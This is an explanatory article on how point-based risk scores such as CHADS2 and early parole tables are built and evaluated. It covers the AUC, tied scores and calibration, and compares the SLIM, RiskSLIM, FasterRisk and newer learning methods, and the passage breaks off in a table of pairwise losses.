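# Optimising the AUC directly in point-based risk scores, and what transparency costs in accuracy

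## What is a point-based risk score, and what does the AUC measure?

A point-based risk score, or point score, predicts how likely an outcome is by adding up a few small whole numbers. Each number is assigned to a fact about the person, such as an age over 75 or an earlier conviction, and a printed table converts the total into a risk. Doctors use point scores to decide who needs treatment, and parole boards have used them to judge who is likely to offend again. People can memorise a point score, add it up at a bedside and check the sum for mistakes. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes point scores as arguably the most popular kind of predictive model for high-stakes decisions over the past century.

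Experts chose the points in many older scores by judgement. Computers can now choose them from data, and the result depends on which measure of success the computer maximises. A common one is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people who will have the outcome above people who will not. Shiina, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*, proposed a way of choosing whole-number points that maximises a close substitute for the AUC. Readers need to know what the AUC counts and what it ignores to judge whether this method makes better scores, and how much accuracy such a simple model loses compared with a complex one.

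### CHADS2 and an older parole score

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Drugs that prevent clots lower that risk but can cause bleeding, so doctors want to know which patients are most likely to have a stroke. *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage, Waterman and colleagues, 2001) introduced and tested the CHADS2 score, which estimates this risk from five risk factors whose initials make up its name.

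| Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure? | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure)? | 1 |
| Age 75 or over? | 1 |
| Diabetes? | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke")? | 2 |

A second table converts the total into a yearly risk of stroke for a patient who takes no drugs against clots.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
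| Risk per year | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

An 80-year-old with diabetes and none of the other conditions has 2 points and a risk of 4.0% a year. A previous stroke would raise the same patient's total to 4 and the risk to 8.5%. UC San Diego Health's *Stroke Risk Assessment (CHADS2, CHA2DS2-VASc)* recommends anticoagulant drugs at 2 points or more.

The risks come from the records of 1,733 American patients aged 65 to 95 who left hospital without a prescription for the anticoagulant warfarin. Only 94 of them returned to hospital with a stroke. These are spread over seven totals, so the risks for the highest totals are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a total of 6 runs from 10.5% to 27.4%.

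Accounts differ on where the CHADS2 points came from. Shiina and colleagues cite CHADS2 as a score made by rounding the weights of a regression model, while Keogh, Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *Validation of the CHADS2 clinical prediction rule to predict ischaemic stroke*, attribute it to expert consensus. Gage and colleagues write that they combined two existing classification schemes and assigned the points, which fits expert consensus better.

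Criminal justice had point scores much earlier. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees on 21 items, giving a man one point for each item that placed him in a group with a below-average violation rate. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints a table in which 1.5% of the men with 16 to 21 points broke parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4. High totals therefore meant low risk, the reverse of CHADS2. Illinois began to use the technique in 1933, and *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) described tables in use in three of the state's prisons.

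### Logistic regression

Many newer scores take their probabilities from logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome. The model gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that apply to a person, and adds a constant. It then passes the sum, *t*, through a formula that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

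A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88% and a sum of −2 gives 12%. To fit the model, a computer looks for the weights with the smallest logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

Ordinary logistic regression produces weights such as 1.45 or 0.47. A point score allows only whole-number weights, but its makers can rescale the total before converting it to a risk with the logistic formula. Liu and colleagues do this in a score for breast lesions, where a total of 2 means a 50.0% risk of cancer and a total of 3 means 57.6%, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.36.

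### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Positive cases are the people who had the outcome, such as a stroke or a rearrest, and negative cases are the people who did not. A doctor or a board treats someone as high-risk if their total is at or above a chosen threshold. For a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of positive cases who are at or above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases who are.

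Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. Keogh and colleagues pooled later studies of CHADS2 and give figures for four cut-offs. The lowest cut-off flagged 92% of the patients who later had a stroke and 88% of those who did not. The highest flagged 33% and 4%, respectively.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these compromises at once. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, with straight lines joining the points. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nobody counts as high-risk, and ends at the top right, where everybody does. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a score unrelated to the outcome, whose curve follows the diagonal, and 1 for a perfect score, whose curve passes through the top left corner.

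### The AUC as a count of pairs

The area has a second meaning, which is easier to work with. Take one positive and one negative case at random. The AUC is the probability that the positive case has the higher score, with ties settled by the toss of a coin. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, write this as a sum over every possible pair, in which a correctly ordered pair earns 1, a tied pair ½ and a wrongly ordered pair 0:

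AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (positive cases × negative cases)

Suppose three people had a stroke, with totals of 3, 2 and 1, and four did not, with totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Pairing each person who had a stroke with each person who did not gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.

| | Negative: 0 | Negative: 1 | Negative: 1 | Negative: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive: 3** | correct | correct | correct | correct |
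| **Positive: 2** | correct | correct | correct | tie |
| **Positive: 1** | correct | tie | tie | wrong |

Eight pairs are in the right order, three tie and one is wrong. The AUC is (8 + 1.5) / 12 = 0.792.

The ROC curve gives the same number. A threshold of 3 flags one of the three positives and none of the four negatives. A threshold of 2 flags two positives and one negative, and a threshold of 1 flags all the positives and three negatives. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.125 + 0.417 + 0.250 = 0.792.

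Medical papers often report the AUC as the "c statistic". Gage and colleagues found 0.82 for CHADS2, against 0.74 and 0.68 for the two schemes it replaced. Keogh and colleagues found only 0.63 for CHADS2, with a wide interval of 0.52 to 0.75. The two CHADS2 figures measure slightly different things. Keogh and colleagues' patients were taking warfarin or aspirin, so they had to adjust the stroke counts for the effect of treatment. They also merged the seven CHADS2 totals into low, moderate and high risk bands before calculating the AUC. A score's AUC depends on which patients it is applied to and how analysts group its totals.

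### Why ties matter

In the example, counting ties as failures, since the score did not put the positive case first, would give an AUC of 8 / 12 = 0.667. Counting them as successes would give 11 / 12 = 0.917. Half credit gives the value midway between the two. It is used because no threshold separates a positive and a negative case with the same total, so the curve moves up and to the right in one diagonal step. As *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) explains, each way of ordering the tied cases would produce a different area, and the diagonal includes half of the area that depends on the order.

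When a model gives almost everyone a different probability, ties are rare and how they are counted hardly matters. CHADS2 has seven possible totals, and some scores have fewer, so a large share of pairs must tie. Suppose a score consists of a single yes-or-no question, to which 60% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases answer yes. It orders 48% of pairs correctly and 8% wrongly, and the other 44% tie. Its AUC is 0.70 if ties get half credit, but 0.48 if they count as errors, which looks worse than guessing even though the question is informative. A comparison between a point score and a model with finely graded probabilities is therefore fair only if both get half credit for ties, or if the analyst has a reason to penalise ties.

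Shiina and colleagues appear to use both conventions. They derive their training method from a formula that counts ties as errors. In their tests, however, one rival method has an AUC of exactly 0.500, with a standard error of zero over five repeats. A score that gives everyone the same total would have this AUC if ties received half credit, but an AUC of 0 if ties counted as errors.

Ties also cause a real loss of ranking ability, however they are counted. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, isolated this effect in another field by asking AI models that read images whether a picture showed something abnormal. On one set of pictures, the yes-or-no answers had an average AUC of 0.584, while the probabilities behind those answers reached 0.811. Across seven answer scales, using the probabilities only to break ties recovered at least 95% of the average gap in AUC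 on every set of images or videos.

Having more distinct scores does not always help, though. When Song and Lee ran one model at higher numerical precision, the number of distinct scores on a set of videos rose from 137 to 65,885, but the AUC only rose from 0.8526 to 0.8527. Extra scores improve a ranking only if they separate positive cases from negative ones that would otherwise tie.

### Calibration

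If we double every total in the worked example, the positives score 6, 4 and 2, and the negatives score 0, 2, 2 and 4. Every pair keeps its order, the three ties remain ties, and the AUC is still 0.792. Any change that keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal leaves the AUC the same, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank.

The AUC therefore doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. Doubling every risk in the CHADS2 table, so that it runs from 3.8% to 36.4%, would double the number of strokes predicted but leave the AUC unchanged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extremely high risk appear safe, but wouldn't change the AUC.

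Such changes destroy calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among people to whom a well-calibrated score gives a risk of 10%, about 10% have the outcome. Researchers usually check calibration with a plot that compares predicted risks with observed rates. A cruder check compares the total numbers of predicted and actual cases.

A model can rank patients well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women with an ovarian tumour, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Conversely, a table that gave every patient in the CHADS2 registry the average stroke rate, 4.4% a year, would be right on average but have an AUC of 0.5. CHADS2 itself has a low AUC, yet Keogh and colleagues found no significant difference between predicted and observed strokes in any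 of its three risk bands. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because there were few strokes and the studies varied a great deal.

Calibration can also worsen as conditions change. Schuessler describes a 1938 Illinois parole table that continued Burgess's work. When another researcher compared it with the records of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, the violation rates were consistently lower than predicted, by about 13% on average, because violations had declined at every score level. Such a decline can leave the ranking of the men unchanged while making every risk printed in the table too high.

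Analysts can often repair such a fault without changing the points, by refitting the table or formula that converts totals into probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX with a further logistic regression, which brought the predictions closer to the observed rates. The AUC did not change, because the refit kept the patients in the same order.

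## How are point scores learned when the AUC is not the target?

Analysts can refit a table of risks without changing the points, but someone has to choose the points first. Until about ten years ago, either a panel of experts chose them or an analyst rounded regression weights. Newer methods search directly among whole-number scores. The best known of these minimise classification errors or logistic loss rather than maximising the AUC.

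### Expert panels and rounded regressions

A panel can choose points without data. Its members agree on a list of inputs and a number of points for each, and researchers test the score on patients afterwards. CHADS2 looks crude for this reason, since it gives four quite different conditions one point each. However, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) cites a 1979 result by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that sums with equal weights often predict about as well as sums with the best weights. Without data, though, a panel cannot tell how much better other points would have done.

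The usual alternative is to fit a logistic regression, rescale its weights and round them. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) quotes the rule used for SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, which was to multiply each weight by 10 and round. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) describes a recent use of the method in a bedside score for atrial fibrillation, whose developers divided nine weights by the smallest one and rounded the results.

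Liu and colleagues give six regression weights to show the effects rounding can have. The table labels the inputs A to F and adds two common ways of rescaling the weights before rounding.

| Input | Weight | Rounded | Doubled, then rounded | Largest set to 5, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.45 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0.87 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.83 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0.47 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
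| F | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Plain rounding gives D, E and F zero points, and makes C worth as much as A although its weight is little more than half as large. It can also reverse the order of two people. Someone with A and D scores higher in the regression than someone with B and C, by 1.92 to 1.70, but lower after rounding, by 1 point to 2. Doubling the weights before rounding gives both people 4 points. Scaling the weights so that the largest is 5 restores the right order, 7 to 6, but F then counts for a fifth as much as A instead of a tenth. Plain rounding also creates many ties, because the 64 possible combinations of the six inputs share only four totals.

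*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) tested these habits on real data, with at most five inputs per score. On records of 41,188 marketing calls by a bank, plain rounding set every weight to zero, so the score gave everyone an 11.9% chance of opening an account. Because 11.3% did open one, the calibration error was only 0.6 percentage points, but the AUC was 0.5.

On records of 22,530 released prisoners, plain rounding left a single input and an AUC of 0.555. Scaling the weights before rounding so that the largest was 5 kept five inputs and raised the AUC to 0.692, but the average gap between predicted and observed risks grew from 7.3 to 24.2 percentage points. The predictions became far too extreme because the totals went into the logistic formula without being scaled back down. In the table above, for example, the last column multiplies every weight by about 3.4, which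 would turn a total of 1 into 3.4 and a predicted risk of 73% into 97%.

Ustun and Rudin also tried refitting the conversion from total points to predicted risks. This spread the risks more sensibly, but it could not restore inputs that rounding had removed or fix scores in which people with higher totals had the outcome less often.

Many analysts also choose the inputs with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets some weights to zero. Keeping only a handful of inputs requires a strong penalty, which also shrinks the remaining weights. Liu and colleagues point out that the analyst is then rounding the weights of a model that already fits worse than an unpenalised one with the same inputs.

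### SLIM: counting errors

The Supersparse Linear Integer Model, or SLIM, skips the regression. Ustun and Rudin wrote the choice of points as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and gave it to a commercial solver. Let *y*ᵢ be +1 if person *i* is a positive case and −1 if a negative one, and let *s*ᵢ be the person's total, including a constant. SLIM predicts the outcome when *s*ᵢ is above zero, so a constant of −3 means that a person needs at least 4 points to count as high-risk. The solver looks for the points that

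minimise (1/N) × Σ [*y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ≤ 0] + C₀ × (number of inputs used) + ε × (sum of absolute points)

The square bracket equals 1 when the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the share of the N people whom the score misclassifies. Each weight must come from a bounded range such as −10 to 10.

C₀ is the gain in accuracy that another input must exceed to be included. With 1,000 people and C₀ = 0.005, the input must correct more than five errors. The last term only breaks ties between equivalent scores. For example, two inputs worth 2 points each give the same predictions as two worth 1 point each if the constant changes to match, and a tiny ε makes the solver choose the smaller numbers.

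Integer-programming solvers need linear inequalities, and the bracket isn't one. SLIM therefore gives each person an error variable ψᵢ, which must be 0 or 1, and adds the constraint

Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − *y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Here γ is a small margin, say 0.5. For a positive case with a total of 3, the right-hand side is −2.5, so ψᵢ can be 0. For a positive case with a total of −2, the right-hand side is 2.5, so ψᵢ must be 1. Mᵢ is the largest value the right-hand side can take, which can be calculated because the points have limits. Minimising the average of the ψᵢ minimises the error rate.

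Similar on-off variables record which inputs the score uses. With these variables, unlike with a rounded regression, an analyst can cap the number of inputs or include high blood pressure only if the score also includes earlier stroke.

If the solver finishes, it has proved that no other score within the limits has a lower objective value on the training data. Ustun and Rudin also prove that restricting points to whole numbers need not reduce training accuracy if the range of points is wide enough, though that range may be too wide for mental arithmetic. A narrow range leaves fewer scores with which to overfit. With 5,000 people and whole-number points between −10 and 10 for each of ten inputs and a constant, Ustun and Rudin's simplest bound implies that the true error rate is at most 6.0 percentage points above the training error rate, with 95% probability.

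Counting errors works badly when the outcome is rare. In the CHADS2 study, for example, a score that called everyone safe would have been right about almost 95% of the patients. SLIM can avoid this with a limit on false alarms:

(negative cases wrongly flagged) / (all negative cases) ≤ chosen limit

The analyst also gives each positive case more weight than all the negative cases together. The solver then finds the score with the highest true positive rate within the limit. This score gives the best attainable point at that position on the ROC curve for the training data.

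SLIM optimises a score for one operating point only. Moving the threshold may give poor results, and a different limit on false alarms may require different point values. In their later paper, Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that SLIM totals won't necessarily have a high AUC, and that SLIM gives no probabilities.

### RiskSLIM: logistic loss and cutting planes

RiskSLIM, the method of that later paper, keeps SLIM's whole-number limits and its charge per input but replaces the count of errors with the average logistic loss:

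minimise (1/N) × Σ log(1 + e^(−*y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of inputs used)

The points usually lie between −5 and 5, and the total goes straight into the logistic formula. A positive case with a total of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum of losses.

The loss is now a curve, which makes the search harder. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that linear problems with whole-number unknowns are much easier to solve than curved ones. Cutting planes replace the curved problem with linear ones. Logistic loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every tangent line lies on or below it. Taking the highest of several tangents at each point gives a rough approximation that never overestimates the loss.

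Suppose a score has one input and no constant, and four people have the input, three of whom are positive cases. The task is to find the whole number of points from −5 to 5 that minimises their average loss. The computer starts with tangents to the loss curve at −5 and 5. It finds the whole number where the approximation formed by these tangents is lowest, calculates the true loss there, and adds a tangent at that point.

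| Round | Tangents at | Lowest point of the copy | Height of the copy there | True loss there | Lowest true loss so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, 5 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 94% |
| 2 | −5, 0, 5 | 1 | 0.443 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 21% |
| 3 | −5, 0, 1, 5 | 2 | 0.544 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 3.4% |
| 4 | −5, 0, 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0% |

No weight can have a true loss below the lowest point of the copy. When that point reaches the lowest true loss found so far, the computer has proved that 1 is the best weight. The optimality gap in the last column is the most the loss could still fall, as a share of the lowest true loss found so far.

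Each weight has eleven possible values, so twenty weights have about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations. Each round of the simple procedure must find the best whole-number solution and prove that it is optimal. In a test with 20 inputs and 50,000 artificial records, Ustun and Rudin found that the procedure stalled in round 86 and still had a poor score after six hours.

Their lattice cutting plane algorithm avoids the stall by running one long search instead of many complete ones. It first allows fractional points, which makes the linear problem easy. For example, if the best value of a weight is 1.4, it splits the problem into one branch where the weight is at most 1 and another where it is at least 2. It adds a tangent whenever it finds a whole-number solution, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best score found so far. On the same test problem, it came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes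 and found the best score in 234 minutes.

The gap is useful even when the search stops early. If a score performs badly and its gap is zero, the cause is the inputs or the limits, and more computing won't help. With a limit of five inputs and at most 20 minutes per problem, Ustun and Rudin closed the gap completely on two of six data sets. The gap was between 3.5% and 9.7% on three others, and 27.8% on a data set for detecting spam e-mails.

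There is a strong case that minimising logistic loss produces good calibration, because the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. In the example, three of the four people had the outcome. If fractional weights were allowed, the loss would be lowest at a weight of about 1.10, which gives a predicted risk of 75%. The whole number 1 gives 73%. A model can match the true probability for everyone only if the true risks follow its formula, and a sum of a few whole numbers may not be flexible enough.

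The argument for the AUC is less direct. A model that gave everyone their true risk would also rank people as well as the inputs allow, so better probabilities should usually mean better ranking. Ustun and Rudin also argue from theory that a "balanced" logistic loss, which gives positive and negative cases equal total weight, is a lower bound on 1 − AUC. But their argument needs an upper bound, because reducing the loss forces the AUC up only if 1 − AUC cannot exceed the loss. Moreover, RiskSLIM minimises the ordinary logistic loss, not the balanced one.

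In their experiments, scores with lower loss usually, but not always, had better AUCs. On 961 breast lesions, a rescaled and rounded regression had a higher loss than RiskSLIM (0.745 against 0.469) but also a slightly higher AUC (0.846 against 0.843).

### FasterRisk: a finer scale and a pool of scores

Because RiskSLIM puts its totals directly into the logistic formula, one point always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, which is a coarse unit. One CHADS2 point multiplies the odds of a stroke by only about 1.5, so RiskSLIM could not have produced the CHADS2 table, which gives one point for each of four conditions.

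FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, divides the total by a multiplier *m* before applying the formula. In their breast-lesion score *m* is about 3.3, so each point has a much smaller effect. Users still add up whole numbers from −5 to 5, and only the printed table of risks changes. FasterRisk minimises logistic loss in three stages, with a fixed limit on the number of inputs.

The first stage uses beam search to look for a good model with real-valued weights. It tries each input alone and keeps the ten with the lowest loss. It then tries adding every other input to each of those ten, keeps the ten best pairs, and continues in this way until it reaches the limit. An early mistake does less harm with ten candidates than with one. The search can still miss inputs that are useful only in combination, because it relies on a good model with five inputs containing a good model with four.

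Next, FasterRisk builds a pool of alternative models. It replaces one input in the best model with another and keeps the new model if its loss is no more than 30% higher, the default limit. Such a collection of near-equal models is called a Rashomon set.

The third stage turns each model in the pool into points. It usually tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value that makes the largest weight 5. For each multiplier, it rounds the scaled weights one at a time. At each step it compares rounding each remaining weight up or down, and makes the change that gives the lowest upper bound on the loss. Later roundings can therefore offset errors from earlier ones, which can't happen when an analyst rounds each weight separately. The stage then keeps the score with the lowest logistic loss.

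Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from rounding. For yes-or-no inputs, a simpler and looser version of it says that the average loss can rise by at most

(1/*m*) × √(Σ *q*ⱼ*u*ⱼ(1 − *u*ⱼ))

where *q*ⱼ is the share of people who have input *j*, and *u*ⱼ is the fractional part of its weight after multiplication by *m*. Weights that are already whole add nothing, and those halfway between two whole numbers add most. With five halfway weights, each for an input that half the people have, and a whole-number constant, the limit is 0.79 for a multiplier of 1 and 0.16 for a multiplier of 5. The first figure guarantees very little, since giving everyone a risk of 50% has a loss of only 0.69.

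This guarantee compares a score with the real-valued model it came from. It doesn't show that the beam search chose the best inputs, so FasterRisk lacks RiskSLIM's proof of optimality. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) speeds up such proofs for real-valued models with few inputs, but their coefficients would still need to be rounded afterwards.

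In return, FasterRisk finishes within minutes, while RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute time limit on one credit dataset once it was allowed more than one input. Liu and colleagues also report higher AUCs for FasterRisk than for RiskSLIM, and attribute the difference to the multipliers.

Experts can choose a score from the pool. Two of the breast-lesion scores have AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new cases, but one uses whether the lesion is oval and the other uses whether the patient is 45 or over. A clinic could pick the one whose inputs its doctors trust more. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) similarly uses SLIM's integer program to search near-optimal scores for ones that are fairer or use fewer inputs.

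### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods change what the score is optimised for. Shiina and colleagues, for instance, limit the points to whole numbers, as RiskSLIM does, but replace the logistic loss with their substitute for the AUC.

Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, choose the points and the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk together. They minimise a penalty that grows with the number of categories by which the score misses and is higher for underestimates than for overestimates. They apply the method to a hospital's score for the risk of falls. Nurses give extra care to patients who seem likely to fall, so when such a patient doesn't fall, nobody knows whether the care was necessary. The method excludes these patients from training. It also sets a minimum distance between the cut-offs,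 because otherwise the medium category could vanish.

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) extends SLIM to several thresholds at once. Its method, RSS-DNB, maximises net benefit, which credits true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted according to the threshold. RSS-DNB solves small problems exactly with an integer program and handles large ones with simulated annealing, a partly random search that does not prove its solution is optimal.

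Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build a score from rules with a single cut-off, such as "aged 70 or over". They add rules one at a time to reduce the remaining logistic loss, and merge repeated rules. The points are decimals: in their score for heart failure, being in one's fifties adds 0.3 and being 70 or over adds 1.6. The method had higher AUCs than AutoScore, an automated version of the regression-to-points approach, on all four yes-or-no tasks, and used 60% fewer rules. They did not compare it with RiskSLIM or FasterRisk.

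AgentScore, by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, is the method most likely to have overtaken the older ones. A large language model proposes medical rules, and ordinary software tests them on patient data and assembles a short checklist with one point per rule. One checklist uses four rules to estimate the risk of death in people with cystic fibrosis. For example, one rule adds a point if lung function has fallen at least 15% from its five-year best. Two points mean high risk.

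AgentScore's software can select rules by their AUC on held-out patients, so it may target the AUC directly, though it cannot prove that its checklist is the best. On eight clinical tasks, AgentScore matched or beat existing methods for learning scores, including RiskSLIM and FasterRisk. Part of its advantage may come from its rules, because it can create new inputs from ratios and changes over time, while RiskSLIM and FasterRisk use a fixed list. The result therefore doesn't show that its search chooses better points from the same inputs.

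| Method | Objective | Output | Optimality guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Agreement among experts | Points | None |
| Rounded regression | Logistic loss before rounding, often with a penalty | Points and risks | None after rounding |
| SLIM | Errors plus a charge per input | Yes-or-no rule | Proof if the solver finishes |
| RiskSLIM | Logistic loss plus a charge per input | Points and risks | Proof, or a known gap |
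| FasterRisk | Logistic loss with a limit on inputs | Pool of scores with risks | Limit on the loss from rounding only |
| Ganjkhanloo and colleagues | Unequal costs of wrong categories | Points and cut-offs | Proof if the solver finishes |
| RSS-DNB | Net benefit at several thresholds, minus a charge per input | Points and stepped risks | Proof for small problems only |
| Gradient boosted scores | Logistic loss for yes-or-no outcomes | Decimal points and risks | None |
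| AgentScore | A chosen measure, such as the AUC, on held-out patients | Checklist with one point per rule | None |

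## Why train a score for its ranking?

Scores often stay in use after the threshold they were designed for has changed. A hospital that gives anticoagulants at 2 CHADS2 points may lower its threshold when a safer drug becomes available, and another hospital may have used a different threshold all along. If a score ranks people well, its users can change the threshold without changing the points. SLIM finds the best points for one threshold, so a different threshold may require new points.

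Some services have no fixed threshold. A clinic with 50 places on a prevention programme may offer them to the 50 patients with the highest scores, regardless of the risks listed in the score's table. *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization* (Cortes and Mohri, 2003) gives the example of a search engine, whose users look at only the first fifty or so of several thousand results. The AUC is an imperfect measure for such uses, because a wrongly ordered pair near the bottom of the list counts as much as one near the top. *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (Yang and Ying, 2022) describes a partial AUC that covers only a chosen range of false positive rates.

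Raw accuracy can also favour a useless score when the outcome is rare. In the CHADS2 registry, a test that caught half the strokes and wrongly flagged 10% of the other patients would be right 88% of the time. Predicting that no one would have a stroke would be right more often, but its AUC would be 0.5, compared with 0.70 for the test.

Ranking may be a useful guide even for people who only want few errors. *Model Selection via the AUC* (Rosset, 2004) found that choosing between models by AUC can lead to fewer future errors than choosing by their error rate on the data at hand.

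### How far error rate and AUC can differ

Two scores can make the same number of errors and still rank people very differently. The table shows two orderings of ten people, from highest score to lowest, where P is a positive case and N a negative one.

| Order | Errors at the best threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| P N N N N N N N N P | 1 | 0.500 |
| N P P N N N N N N N | 1 | 0.875 |

In the first order, the best threshold flags only the top person and misses the positive case at the bottom. That person scores below all eight negatives, so only 8 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly. In the second, the best threshold flags the top three people, one of them wrongly. Each positive case scores above seven of the eight negatives, so 14 pairs are ranked correctly.

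Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, proved a limit on how bad the ranking can be:

1 − AUC ≤ (error rate) / (share of people in the rarer class)

For the ten people, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the first order has the lowest AUC possible with one error. If half the people are positive cases, an error rate of 4% guarantees an AUC of at least 0.92. If only 5% are positive cases, the same error rate guarantees an AUC of at least 0.20, which is too low to be useful.

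Cortes and Mohri worked out the average AUC for a given number of errors, assuming that every ranking with that many errors is equally likely. For given false positive and false negative rates, it is

average AUC = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2

One missed positive among the ten people gives an average AUC of 0.75, and one false alarm gives 0.94. Over all the ways of making one error, the AUC averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.16, although the accuracy is always 0.90. With five positives and five negatives, the average AUC would be exactly 0.90 and the standard deviation only 0.07.

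In general, the average AUC across possible rankings rises with accuracy, but equals it only when the two classes are the same size. AUC varies more around this average as the classes become more uneven in size and errors increase. Fewer errors therefore usually mean a better ranking, though exceptions are more likely when the outcome is rare. But real training methods don't pick rankings at random, so we can't infer from this variation how much AUC training would gain.

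Cortes and Mohri also tested RankBoost, which adds up many simple rules, choosing each one to reduce the number of wrongly ordered pairs. On the Pima diabetes data, its AUC was 0.848, against 0.767 for an earlier method that improved the AUC only locally. Both methods targeted the AUC, so this comparison is little evidence of whether targeting it helps. In separate experiments, they found that AdaBoost, a similar method that doesn't work with pairs, had almost as good an AUC as RankBoost and made fewer classification errors.

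### True probabilities already give the best ranking

The main objection to AUC training is that accurate probabilities make it unnecessary. Take two people with true risks of 30% and 10%. The AUC counts them as a pair only if exactly one of them has the outcome. The chance that only the first person has it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that only the second does is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Ranking the first person higher is therefore right in 27 out of 34 cases where the pair counts. In any such pair, the person with the higher true risk is more likely to be the one with the outcome, so no ranking has a higher expected AUC than one by true risk.

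*Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve* (Liu, 2021) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem, to show that ranking by true risk gives the highest possible true positive rate at every false positive rate. This ranking is therefore best at every threshold. A logistic regression whose formula matches the true risks will approach it as the data grow, without special training.

Fitted models only come close to the true risks, so theorists have asked whether coming close is enough. They call a loss consistent with the AUC if, as a model's loss approaches the lowest value any function of the inputs could reach, its AUC must approach the highest possible value. Kotłowski and colleagues proved this for the balanced logistic loss, in which both classes count equally. Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, extended the result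 to the ordinary logistic loss:

shortfall in AUC ≤ √(excess logistic loss) / (√2 × *p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of positive cases, and both the shortfall and the excess are measured against the best possible function. If the excess loss is 0.0001, the AUC is at most 0.03 below its maximum when half the people are positive cases, but it could be as much as 0.15 below when only 5% are. So the guarantee is weak for rare outcomes unless the model is very close to the best one.

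The usual alternative is a pairwise loss, which penalises each pair according to the difference *t* between the scores of the positive and negative cases. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) worked out which of these losses are consistent with AUC.

| Pairwise loss | Penalty | Consistent with the AUC? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−*t*)) | Yes |
| Exponential | e^(−*t*) | Yes |
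| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − *t*)² | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − *t*) | No |

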